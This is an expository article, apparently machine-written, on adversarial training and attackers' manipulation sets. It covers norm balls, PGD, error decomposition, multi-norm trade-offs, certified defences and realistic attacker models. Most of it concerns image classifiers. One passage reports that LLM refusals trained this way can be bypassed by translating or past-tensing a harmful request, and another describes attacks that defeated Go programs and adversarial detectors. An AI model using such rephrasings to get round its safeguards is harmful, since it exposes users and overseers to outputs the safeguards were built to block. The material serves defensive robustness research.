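# Attackers' manipulation sets and the search for the strongest attack in adversarial training

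## How adversarial training works and what it assumes

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models withstand inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters (its weights) until the model does well on a collection of examples. In adversarial training, the algorithm first alters the examples to make the current model fail, then adjusts the weights so that the model does well on the altered versions. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s, and it has become the most widely used defence against such inputs. The defender has to specify which changes an attacker can make and supply a search procedure to find the most damaging of them.

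### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and added a faint pattern about as strong as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

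Their explanation relies on the fact that a classifier adds up many weighted inputs. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ pixel values by a small amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that pushes the sum the same way, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, which is large in a photograph, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This calculation is exact for a linear model but only suggestive for a deep network. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect because its upward and downward pushes mostly cancel.

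That difference matters for defence because adding noise to the training data would take much less computation than attacking it. Goodfellow and colleagues tried both on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Without defence, their network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training on noisy digits left the figure at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. A larger version of the network, trained on attacked digits, misclassified 17.9%.

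Adversarial examples also occur outside the domain of images. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to play against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and these opponents won more than 97% of their games. They did not play Go well, but won by drawing KataGo into serious blunders, which human experts could learn to do without a computer's help. The attacker could only make legal moves, so the only inputs it could give KataGo were board positions that those moves could bring about.

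### Threat models and manipulation sets

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning in these terms. The attacker's goal may be to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or extract private information from it. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box", where the attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers. Abilities include control over the training data, the model itself, or the inputs a trained model receives.

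Adversarial training addresses attackers who alter a trained model's inputs to get wrong outputs. Defenders usually assume these attackers have white-box knowledge of the model. Few real attackers do, but as NIST explains, the assumption lets defenders test against the worst case.

The attacker's abilities enter the mathematics through the manipulation set. For an original input $x$, let $U(x)$ stand for all the inputs into which the attacker can turn $x$. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, uses this set to define the robust risk of a model $h$:

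$$R_U(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}[h(z)\neq y]\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution that produces the data, $y$ is the right answer for $x$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the model errs and 0 otherwise. Robust risk is the probability, for an example drawn from $D$, that at least one input in $U(x)$ makes the model err. If $U(x)$ contains only $x$, robust risk is the ordinary error rate. The definition also assumes that $y$ remains the right answer for every input in $U(x)$. This assumption fails if the attacker is allowed to change a 3 into an 8.

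The standard choice for $U(x)$ is a norm ball, meaning every input within some fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Three ways of measuring distance are common:

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. With a limit of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, an attacker may alter every pixel value, each by at most 8.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It permits a fairly large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them.
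- The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, a total budget that the attacker can spend anywhere.

An attacker who raises one pixel by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone has made a change of size 4 in $\ell_\infty$, 5 in $\ell_2$ and 7 in $\ell_1$. A norm ball, which contains every change up to a chosen size, is easy to write down and search, but it can't describe what an opponent can do to the Go program KataGo. Montasser notes that in image work, a small $\ell_\infty$ ball represents changes too slight to see.

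### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that later work took over. Let $\theta$ be the weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The aim is to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)}L(\theta,z,y)\Big]$$

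The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the input in $U(x)$ with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep this highest loss low. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Mądry and colleagues valued the formula for its guarantee. If the loss is small at the worst point of $U(x)$, then no input in $U(x)$ fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses. The guarantee covers only inputs in $U(x)$, and it requires the true maximum, which a defender can rarely compute for a deep network.

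One training step runs as follows.

1. The algorithm takes an example $(x,y)$ from the training data, say a photograph of a frog with the label "frog".
2. Keeping the weights fixed, it searches $U(x)$ for the input $z$ with the highest loss.
3. It works out how the loss at $z$ depends on the weights and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The label is still "frog".

When the algorithm returns to the same photograph on a later pass, it searches again, because the weights have changed and the $z$ that was worst before may now be harmless.

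Step 3 updates the weights as if the worst $z$ were fixed, although $z$ shifts as the weights change. For smooth losses with a single worst point, Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that this still moves the weights in the right direction, because the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that point. Deep networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, since their losses have kinks and the search returns a local maximum that may not be the highest one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems but argued that the update still reduces the loss at whatever adversarial example the search has found. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training examples fell steadily.

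The three steps do not require a formula for the attack. In *Learner Knowledge Levels in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Dai and Mittal (2022) observe that the defender only has to query the attack, supplying an example and the current model and receiving an altered input. Certified defences, which prove robustness mathematically, need more, because they require the exact form of the manipulation. Query access is still a strong assumption. Dai and Mittal count access to the attacker's true procedure as "full knowledge", and they place most existing defences in that category. They argue that in practice a defender has partial knowledge, a collection of approximations to what the attacker will do.

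The simplest method for the search in step 2 is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, whose sign at each pixel shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so that $z=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, this single step lands exactly on the worst point of the $\ell_\infty$ ball. For a deep network it only approximates the worst point, but it takes little computation, which made adversarial training practical in 2014.

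Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. Mądry and colleagues started it from a random point in the ball. At each step it moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, and if the result has left the ball, it returns to the nearest point inside:

$$z^{t+1}=\Pi_{U(x)}\big(z^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,z^{t},y))\big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection back into the allowed set. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, it limits each pixel's total change to at most $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 in a ball of radius 8. Each weight update therefore took about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

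Besides requiring more computation, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images. After ordinary training, the larger CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues tested classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Very small networks trained against PGD ended up giving the same answer for every image. By 2020, according to figures that Montasser cites, the best accuracy under attack had reached about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Researchers now apply the same objective to language models. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, for instance, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) search a set of changes to the numerical vectors (embeddings) into which a language model converts the words of a prompt.

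### From the measured risk to the true one

When training ends, the defender knows how often the model errs on the training examples under the attack that training used. What the defender wants to know is how often it will err on new inputs when a real attacker does everything in that attacker's power. To compare the two, let $T(x)$ be the true manipulation set and $S(x)$ the set that the defender assumed. Let $A$ be the attack used in training, which returns one point of $S(x)$. For a given model, define four risks:

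- $R_T$, the probability that at least one input in $T(x)$ makes the model err;
- $R_S$, the same probability for $S(x)$;
- $R_A$, the probability that the particular input returned by $A$ makes the model err;
- $\hat R_A$, the share of the training examples on which $A$ makes the model err.

Then

$$R_T-\hat R_A=\underbrace{(R_T-R_S)}_{\text{specification error}}+\underbrace{(R_S-R_A)}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\underbrace{(R_A-\hat R_A)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

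The identity holds for every model, however it was trained, because $R_S$ and $R_A$ each appear in the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a version with only specification and sampling error, taking the exact worst case in $S(x)$ as given. The remaining term is the difference between the true worst-case risk and the risk under one particular attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

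As a hypothetical example, suppose a model errs on 20% of its training examples under the training attack, and on 30% of new examples under the same attack. A perfect search of the assumed set would fool it on 35% of new examples, and the real attacker, who has means the defender never considered, can fool it on 60%. Sampling error is then 10 percentage points, optimisation error 5 and specification error 25. The measured 20% understates the true risk by 40 points, and a better search could have revealed only 5 of them.

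Specification error can also be negative. If $S(x)$ contains everything in $T(x)$ and more, $R_S$ is at least as large as $R_T$, and the defender has prepared for attacks that the real attacker can't make. If the real attacker could fool the same model on only 25% of inputs, specification error would be −10 points. If each set contains inputs that the other lacks, the sign depends on the model.

Assuming a very large set can also cause problems, because the identity describes only the difference between two risks, and an oversized set can raise both. In an extreme case mentioned by Mądry and colleagues, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier can tell what was in it. A set that is too small can leave the classifier vulnerable to larger changes. Their MNIST network, trained for changes of up to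 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when the attack went slightly beyond that limit.

Optimisation error, by contrast, is never negative, because the input that $A$ returns belongs to $S(x)$ and cannot be worse than the worst input there. Uesato and colleagues therefore stress that a test with any one attack gives only a lower bound on the risk. The bound can be very loose. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD, with the same ball in both tests.

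Sampling error exists in all machine learning, but adversarial training seems to make it worse. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* that adversarially trained models can fit their training examples completely, even for large $\varepsilon$, and still make many errors on new, unattacked images. They suggest pre-training and unlabelled data as remedies. More data of the same kind may not always be enough. Montasser proved that for some classes of models, ordinary learning succeeds but minimising the robust risk on the training examples can fail badly, as can any other method that picks a single model from the class. A majority vote among several models, each trained on a carefully chosen part of the data, avoids this failure.

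It is not always clear which gap a failure belongs to. Hu and colleagues point out that adversarially trained language models may refuse a harmful request and then comply when a user translates it or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to sampling error, because the rephrased request is natural language that the training data happened not to cover. One could equally call it a specification error, because attackers rephrase requests and $S(x)$ should have included such rephrasings. The diagnosis affects the remedy, which is more varied prompts for a sampling error and a larger $S(x)$ for a specification error.

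For some simpler models, optimisation and sampling error can be bounded together. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) studied support vector regression, a method that predicts a band of values rather than a single value. An adversarial region usually contains infinitely many points, so they train on a finite selection and use only the training data to derive upper and lower bounds on the risk over the whole region. The user still has to specify the region, but the bounds hold for any region that contains the selected points, so the user can train against mild attacks and then bound the risk from stronger ones.

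## Why a defence needs an assumed set of manipulations

A defender who could prepare for every possible change to an input would have no specification error. The usual argument that this is impossible has two steps. First, if an attacker can submit anything, a classifier has nothing to be robust to, so the defender has to assume some limit. Second, the choice of limit matters because a model that withstands one set of changes may fail under another. The first step does not apply to systems that can decline an input, and the second depends on how much the attacker can change.

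### Attackers without limits

If $U(x)$ contains every possible input, any classifier that gives at least two different answers has a robust risk of 1, because for every picture some input gets an answer other than the picture's label. Only a classifier that gives the same answer to everything does better, and with ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time.

With a set this large, however, the original label is wrong for some inputs in $U(x)$. If the attacker replaces a photograph of a frog with a real photograph of a truck, the answer "truck" counts as an error although it is correct. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that the standard definition measures how stable a model's answers are, not whether they are right. If the definition required correct answers instead, a perfect classifier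 would withstand even an unlimited attacker.

Real classifiers make errors, though, and an attacker who finds a single misclassified input can submit it over and over, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Beyond Perturbations*. Finding one may take no skill. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on such inputs. Gilmer and colleagues also cite an experiment on artificial data in which a powerful attacker reliably found errors in a model whose ordinary error rate was below one in 100 million.

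Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless obtained a guarantee against unlimited attackers. Their learner may decline to answer, and it receives a whole batch of submitted inputs, without labels, before selecting which ones to decline.

1. The learner trains an ordinary classifier $h$ on labelled examples.
2. The attacker, who knows everything about $h$, submits a batch of inputs.
3. The learner looks for another classifier $c$ of the same family that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the submitted inputs.
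4. It declines every input on which $h$ and $c$ disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such $c$.

The method assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the family. So if $h$ errs on many submitted inputs, the family contains at least one suitable $c$, the true rule. With $n$ training examples, $n$ submitted inputs and a family of complexity $d$ (its VC dimension), the rate at which the learner declines ordinary inputs and its error rate on the attacker's inputs both shrink roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$.

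But the learner may decline most of what the attacker submits, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) note in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*. That may be acceptable for an image filter that can pass doubtful cases to a person, but the Go program KataGo has to make a move. The learner also needs the batch of unlabelled inputs, which Goldwasser and colleagues proved necessary, according to a follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021). The follow-up adds that such algorithms are not robust to small changes in the usual sense, since at best they decline an altered image instead of classifying it correctly. A defender who wants correct answers to attacked inputs still has to assume a limit on the attacker's manipulations.

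### Two classifiers and two budgets

A small example shows why the choice of limit matters. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each input have 101 features. Feature 1 equals $y$, and the other 100 are weak features, each equal to $0.2y$. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and outputs the sign of the total. Its margin is $y$ times that total, so a positive margin means the output is correct.

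Classifier A uses only feature 1, with weight 1, and has a margin of 1. Classifier B uses only the weak features, with weight 0.1 each, and has a margin of $100\times0.1\times0.2=2$. Both classify every unmanipulated input correctly.

As in the calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget does best to change only the feature with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the margin by the budget times that absolute weight. In general, the worst margin is the original margin minus the budget times the dual norm of the weights. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms are dual to each other.

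| Attack | Worst margin of A | Worst margin of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 0.3 | $1-0.3\times1=0.7$ | $2-0.3\times10=-1$ |
| $\ell_1$, budget 5 | $1-5\times1=-4$ | $2-5\times0.1=1.5$ |

A defender who expects the $\ell_\infty$ attack should choose A, and one who expects the $\ell_1$ attack should choose B, but no linear classifier survives both. Let $a$ be the weight on feature 1 and $S$ the sum of the absolute weights on the weak features. The margin is then at most $|a|+0.2S$. A classifier survives the $\ell_\infty$ attack only if its margin exceeds $0.3(|a|+S)$, which requires $S<7|a|$. Its margin is therefore less than $2.4|a|$, but the $\ell_1$ attacker can lower it by $5|a|$ by changing feature 1 alone. Adding a constant to the total does not help, because it raises the margin for one class by as much as it lowers the margin for the other.

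A nonlinear classifier can survive both:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(12\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{101}x_i\Big)$$

When $y=+1$, the total is $12+20=32$. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker cannot reverse the sign of feature 1 and can lower the weak sum only from 20 to $-10$, which leaves a total of 2. The $\ell_1$ attacker must change feature 1 by more than 1 to reverse its sign, which leaves less than 4 for the weak features, so the total stays above $-12+16=4$. Because the rule uses only the sign of feature 1, changing that feature further after its sign has reversed does not lower the total.

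If the $\ell_\infty$ budget rises from 0.3 to 0.4, no classifier is robust to both attacks. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can then change every weak feature from $0.2$ to $-0.2$, which turns an input with $y=+1$ into $(1,-0.2,\dots,-0.2)$. The $\ell_1$ attacker can produce the same input from an input with $y=-1$ by changing feature 1 from $-1$ to $1$. A classifier can give only one answer for this input, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

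Mixing the attacks has a similar effect even at the original budgets. An attacker can use two-thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ budget to move every feature 0.2 towards zero, which sets the weak features to zero and leaves 0.8 in feature 1. A third of the $\ell_1$ budget is enough to remove that remainder, so both classes end up as the same row of zeros. A defender who had specified both norms, but not their combination, would have missed this attack.

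### Trade-offs between types of manipulation

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved a general version for noisy data. In their model, a strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with some fixed probability of at least one half, and $d$ weak features follow normal distributions with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Because $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, each weak feature carries little information when $d$ is large. They showed that if one attack has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$ and the other has an $\ell_1$ budget of 2, the average of the robust risks under the two attacks is at least 1/2 for every classifier, linear or not, which is no better than always answering $+1$.

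In the proof, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts each weak feature by $2\eta$, so that the weak features look as they would under the opposite label. The $\ell_1$ attacker reverses $x_0$. An input with $y=+1$ after the $\ell_\infty$ attack then has the same distribution as an input with $y=-1$ after the $\ell_1$ attack, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add to exactly 100%, and stronger versions of the attacks cannot raise the sum.

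They proved a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ changes paired with small rotations and shifts. They estimated the trade-off numerically for one setting, in which a shift can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. One classifier errs on fewer than 10% of inputs under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and another on fewer than 10% under shifts, but any single classifier has an error rate of at least about 42.5% when averaged over the two attacks.

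Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that these distributions are far simpler than photographs, so they also trained networks on CIFAR-10. They limited $\ell_\infty$ changes to 4 and $\ell_1$ changes to 2,000, on the 0–255 scale. The "both" network trained on whichever attack was more effective on each image, and the last column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

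| Trained against | Unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against both attacks gives the best protection against an attacker who can choose between them, but accuracy is 5.3 percentage points lower against $\ell_\infty$ and 3.7 lower against $\ell_1$ than with the specialised networks. The losses were larger on MNIST. Separate networks reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, while the best joint network withstood all three on only 52.4% of images. Part of that loss came from a poor search during training rather than a conflict between the sets.

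Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that mix two types of change. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes lowered the joint CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations, mixing the two lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. They had proved that mixing norm-bounded changes gives an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, and trained networks behave almost linearly near the data.

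Later methods have done better against several norms at once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combined three norms in a single PGD-style search and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against all of them from 40.6% to 47.0%. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, improved on the state of the art. Accuracy against a union of sets still cannot exceed accuracy against the hardest set in it, so adding a type of change can lower a given model's accuracy but never raise it.

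A defender who assumes no manipulation has also chosen a set, the empty one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, uses an example with many weak features to explain why robust training lowers ordinary accuracy. Averaging enough of these features gives an excellent classifier, but a robust classifier has to ignore them. Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. Gilmer and colleagues point out that, for one published defence, a defender would have to expect the assumed attack at least 7.1% of the time to prefer the defence to none.

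### Sets that are too large

Assuming a larger norm ball may not help a defender who is unsure of the attacker's abilities, as Gilmer and colleagues show. They tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, letting the attacker alter the background freely as long as the digit stayed legible. The network classified none of the altered images correctly. These images were so far from the originals, in every norm, that a ball large enough to contain them would also have contained pictures of other digits.

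Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied "invariance-based" adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. These are the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples because they change the true label but not the model's answer. For example, an attacker redraws a 3 as a 5 and the model still answers 3.

For a given image, let $\varepsilon^*$ be the distance to the nearest image that people would put in another class. Norms do not match human judgement, so some images farther away than $\varepsilon^*$ still belong to the original class. If the defender trains for a radius below $\varepsilon^*$, these more distant images may still fool the model. If the radius is above $\varepsilon^*$, a model that meets the training goal must give the original label to an image that people would put in another class. Muthukumar and colleagues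 illustrate this with two changes to a photograph of a rose hip. One leaves the fruit recognisable and the other turns the picture into something else, but both have the same $\ell_\infty$ size, so any radius that includes one also includes the other.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original classification task. If a distance always placed images of the same class nearer to each other than to images of any other class, one could classify any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

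To measure the effect, they altered MNIST digits within fixed limits and asked 40 people to label the results. With $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, an automated procedure changed people's answer for 37% of images, and careful editing by hand did so for 88%. They then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate under changes of that size. On the automated examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the set of changes it covered included some that alter the correct label.

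Training against even modest sets of manipulations made networks somewhat insensitive to changes that alter people's answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had already identified such insensitivity in ordinary deep networks, and Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training for norm-bounded robustness made it worse. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same effect in networks they had trained for $\ell_\infty$ changes smaller than 0.1. They compared models on the automatically generated examples of size 0.3 that had changed people's answer. An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these examples, while a network trained with PGD for changes of size 0.3 agreed with them on none.

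Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the test images do not include such cases. For example, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good clue that the digit is an 8, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect it. A model can score well by relying on that clue, although the number of bright pixels does not make a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the effect, but models trained for large changes still did worse than an undefended one. Most of this evidence comes from MNIST, the only image collection on which researchers had achieved strong robustness at the time. Tramèr and colleagues warn that CIFAR-10 may soon have the same problem, since some defences aim to resist changes of 32 on the 0–255 scale and changes of 25 can already mislead people.

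### Certified defences and randomised smoothing

Certified defences replace the search for the worst input with a proof that no input in the assumed set changes the model's answer. This deals with optimisation error but not specification error, because the proof takes the set as given. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods that work this way.

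Interval bound propagation starts with a range for every input value, such as each pixel plus or minus $\varepsilon$. It then computes, layer by layer, the range that each number inside the network can take. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no input within the starting ranges can change the prediction. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an input even when no attack exists. The defender has to train the network specially to keep the ranges narrow.

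Randomised smoothing can use almost any existing model. It adds random noise to the input many times and answers with the class that the model gives most often. A small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the vote only slightly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, let $p_1$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_2$ that of the runner-up. No change smaller than

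$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

in $\ell_2$ norm can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, then $r$ is about 0.64. In practice the defender estimates both probabilities from a finite sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

The formula contains no attack, but the choice of noise depends on the assumed set of manipulations. As Montasser and colleagues explain, Gaussian noise suits $\ell_2$ changes, and other sets need different noise. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended the method to certify against several threat models at once, though the defender still has to list them. A certificate for a norm ball is unlikely to cover a rotation or a shift. Moving an image sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks,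 but it is a large change in any norm for most images.

Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate shows only that a classifier's answer is stable. A classifier that always gave the same answer would receive a certificate for every input, and an input that an attacker has already altered may receive one too. They worry that the word "certified" will lead users to drop other precautions.

### The order of play

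Robust risk assumes that the defender moves first and the attacker responds, because the worst input in $U(x)$ is the worst one for a model that already exists. Gilmer and colleagues consider the case where the attacker has to move first. The attacker's procedure then cannot depend on the defender's model, so it produces inputs from some fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples from that distribution, label them and train on them without describing the attacker's abilities. As an example, they cite a spam filter designed to handle deliberate misspellings, a common trick at the time.

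If the attacker's method depends on the model, retraining the model changes the attacks, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. In the example with two linear classifiers, a defender who knows that the attacker will use $\ell_\infty$ changes can safely choose A, but an attacker who waits to see A will use $\ell_1$ changes instead. A defender who moves first therefore has to consider the whole manipulation set, which describes everything the attacker could do.

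Researchers have overrated some defences because of confusion about whether the attacker can respond to the defence. Several groups proposed detectors that recognise adversarial examples by their statistics. Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the detectors they examined, using attacks that took the detector into account. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that the detectors might have had some value against attackers who could not respond, but the proposals had not made clear which case they addressed.

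Moving second does not guarantee that the defender can succeed. The two attacks in Tramèr and Boneh's proof ignore the classifier, so the attacker could announce them in advance and choose between them at random, with equal probability, for each input. Even with unlimited samples, the defender would be right only half the time, because the attacked inputs no longer contain enough information about the label.

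### Partial robustness outside the set

One objection is that the exact set matters little in practice, because a model trained for one set often gains some robustness to others. The CIFAR-10 figures partly support this. The network that Tramèr and Boneh trained only on $\ell_1$ changes classified 53.4% of images correctly under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, while an undefended network classified none correctly.

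Training against $\ell_1$ changes must have taught the network something more general about the images, because overlap between the two sets doesn't explain this gain. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an $\ell_1$ budget of 2,000 spread evenly over them changes each by only about 0.65. The $\ell_\infty$ attack changed each by up to 4. A defender who cannot describe the real set can therefore do much better with an imperfect set than with none.

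The gain is uneven, however. In the other direction, from $\ell_\infty$ training to the $\ell_1$ attack, accuracy was only 16.4%. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations and shifts classified no images correctly under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. On MNIST, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network reached 12.1% against $\ell_1$ changes, no better than the undefended network's 12.4%. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that defending a language model against one class of attacks can even make it more vulnerable to others.

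A defender can't tell from the training objective which of these outcomes to expect, so they have to measure robustness to an unforeseen attack rather than rely on a guarantee. An average over attack types is the wrong measure if the attacker can choose among them. The $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network averages about 44% over the two norms, but an attacker who knows its weakness will use $\ell_1$ changes and reduce it to 16.4%.

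## Why the real set is hard to write down

The sets in these experiments have short formulas because researchers picked them for study. To protect a deployed system, a defender has to describe what real attackers can do. Attackers' limits usually come from what the altered input still has to accomplish. For example, a pirated film has to stay watchable, and a malicious program has to run.

### Five kinds of attacker

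Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the inputs open to them, which they call the attacker's action space.

| Action space | Starting point | Limit on the input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | A person cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | It keeps the content of the original | Illegal stream of a boxing match |
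| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks or sounds genuine to a person | Disguise that fools a face scanner while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the copyrighted original. The viewers know the stream is pirated and accept cropping, a wide border or a picture filmed off a television screen. Such changes affect nearly every pixel, so they lie far outside any small norm ball. Training the matching system only on small perturbations would prepare it for changes that the pirate has no reason to prefer.

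Crude, visible changes can also defeat a model that withstands subtle ones. Gilmer and colleagues drew lines at random angles across MNIST digits and ran the results through the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. They needed a median of six attempts to find an error, without any knowledge of the network's weights or training data.

As of 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could find no real product or service whose attackers needed the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original. An attacker may prefer a subtle change, which is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, but can make an obvious one if that fails. Yet in well over fifty defence papers, the attacker could make only small changes, within a norm ball, to an input drawn at random from the data.

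The random starting point is also unrealistic for many attackers. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, so $U(x)$ is the same for every spam message $x$ and contains all messages that deliver the advertisement. If even one of these messages gets past the filter, the robust risk on spam is 1.

### Limits on meaning and function

A malware author may change a program in any way that keeps it working. That limit is easy to put into words, but there is no formula for the programs that satisfy it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explained the difficulty in terms of two spaces. The attacker works in the "problem space" of actual programs. The classifier works in the "feature space" of number lists, because a fixed procedure $\varphi$ first converts each program $o$ into a feature vector $\varphi(o)$.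 The vector may record, for instance, which permissions an app requests and which web addresses it contains. From the classifier's side, the manipulation set is

$$U(o)=\{\varphi(o') : o' \text{ is a valid program that the attacker can make from } o\}$$

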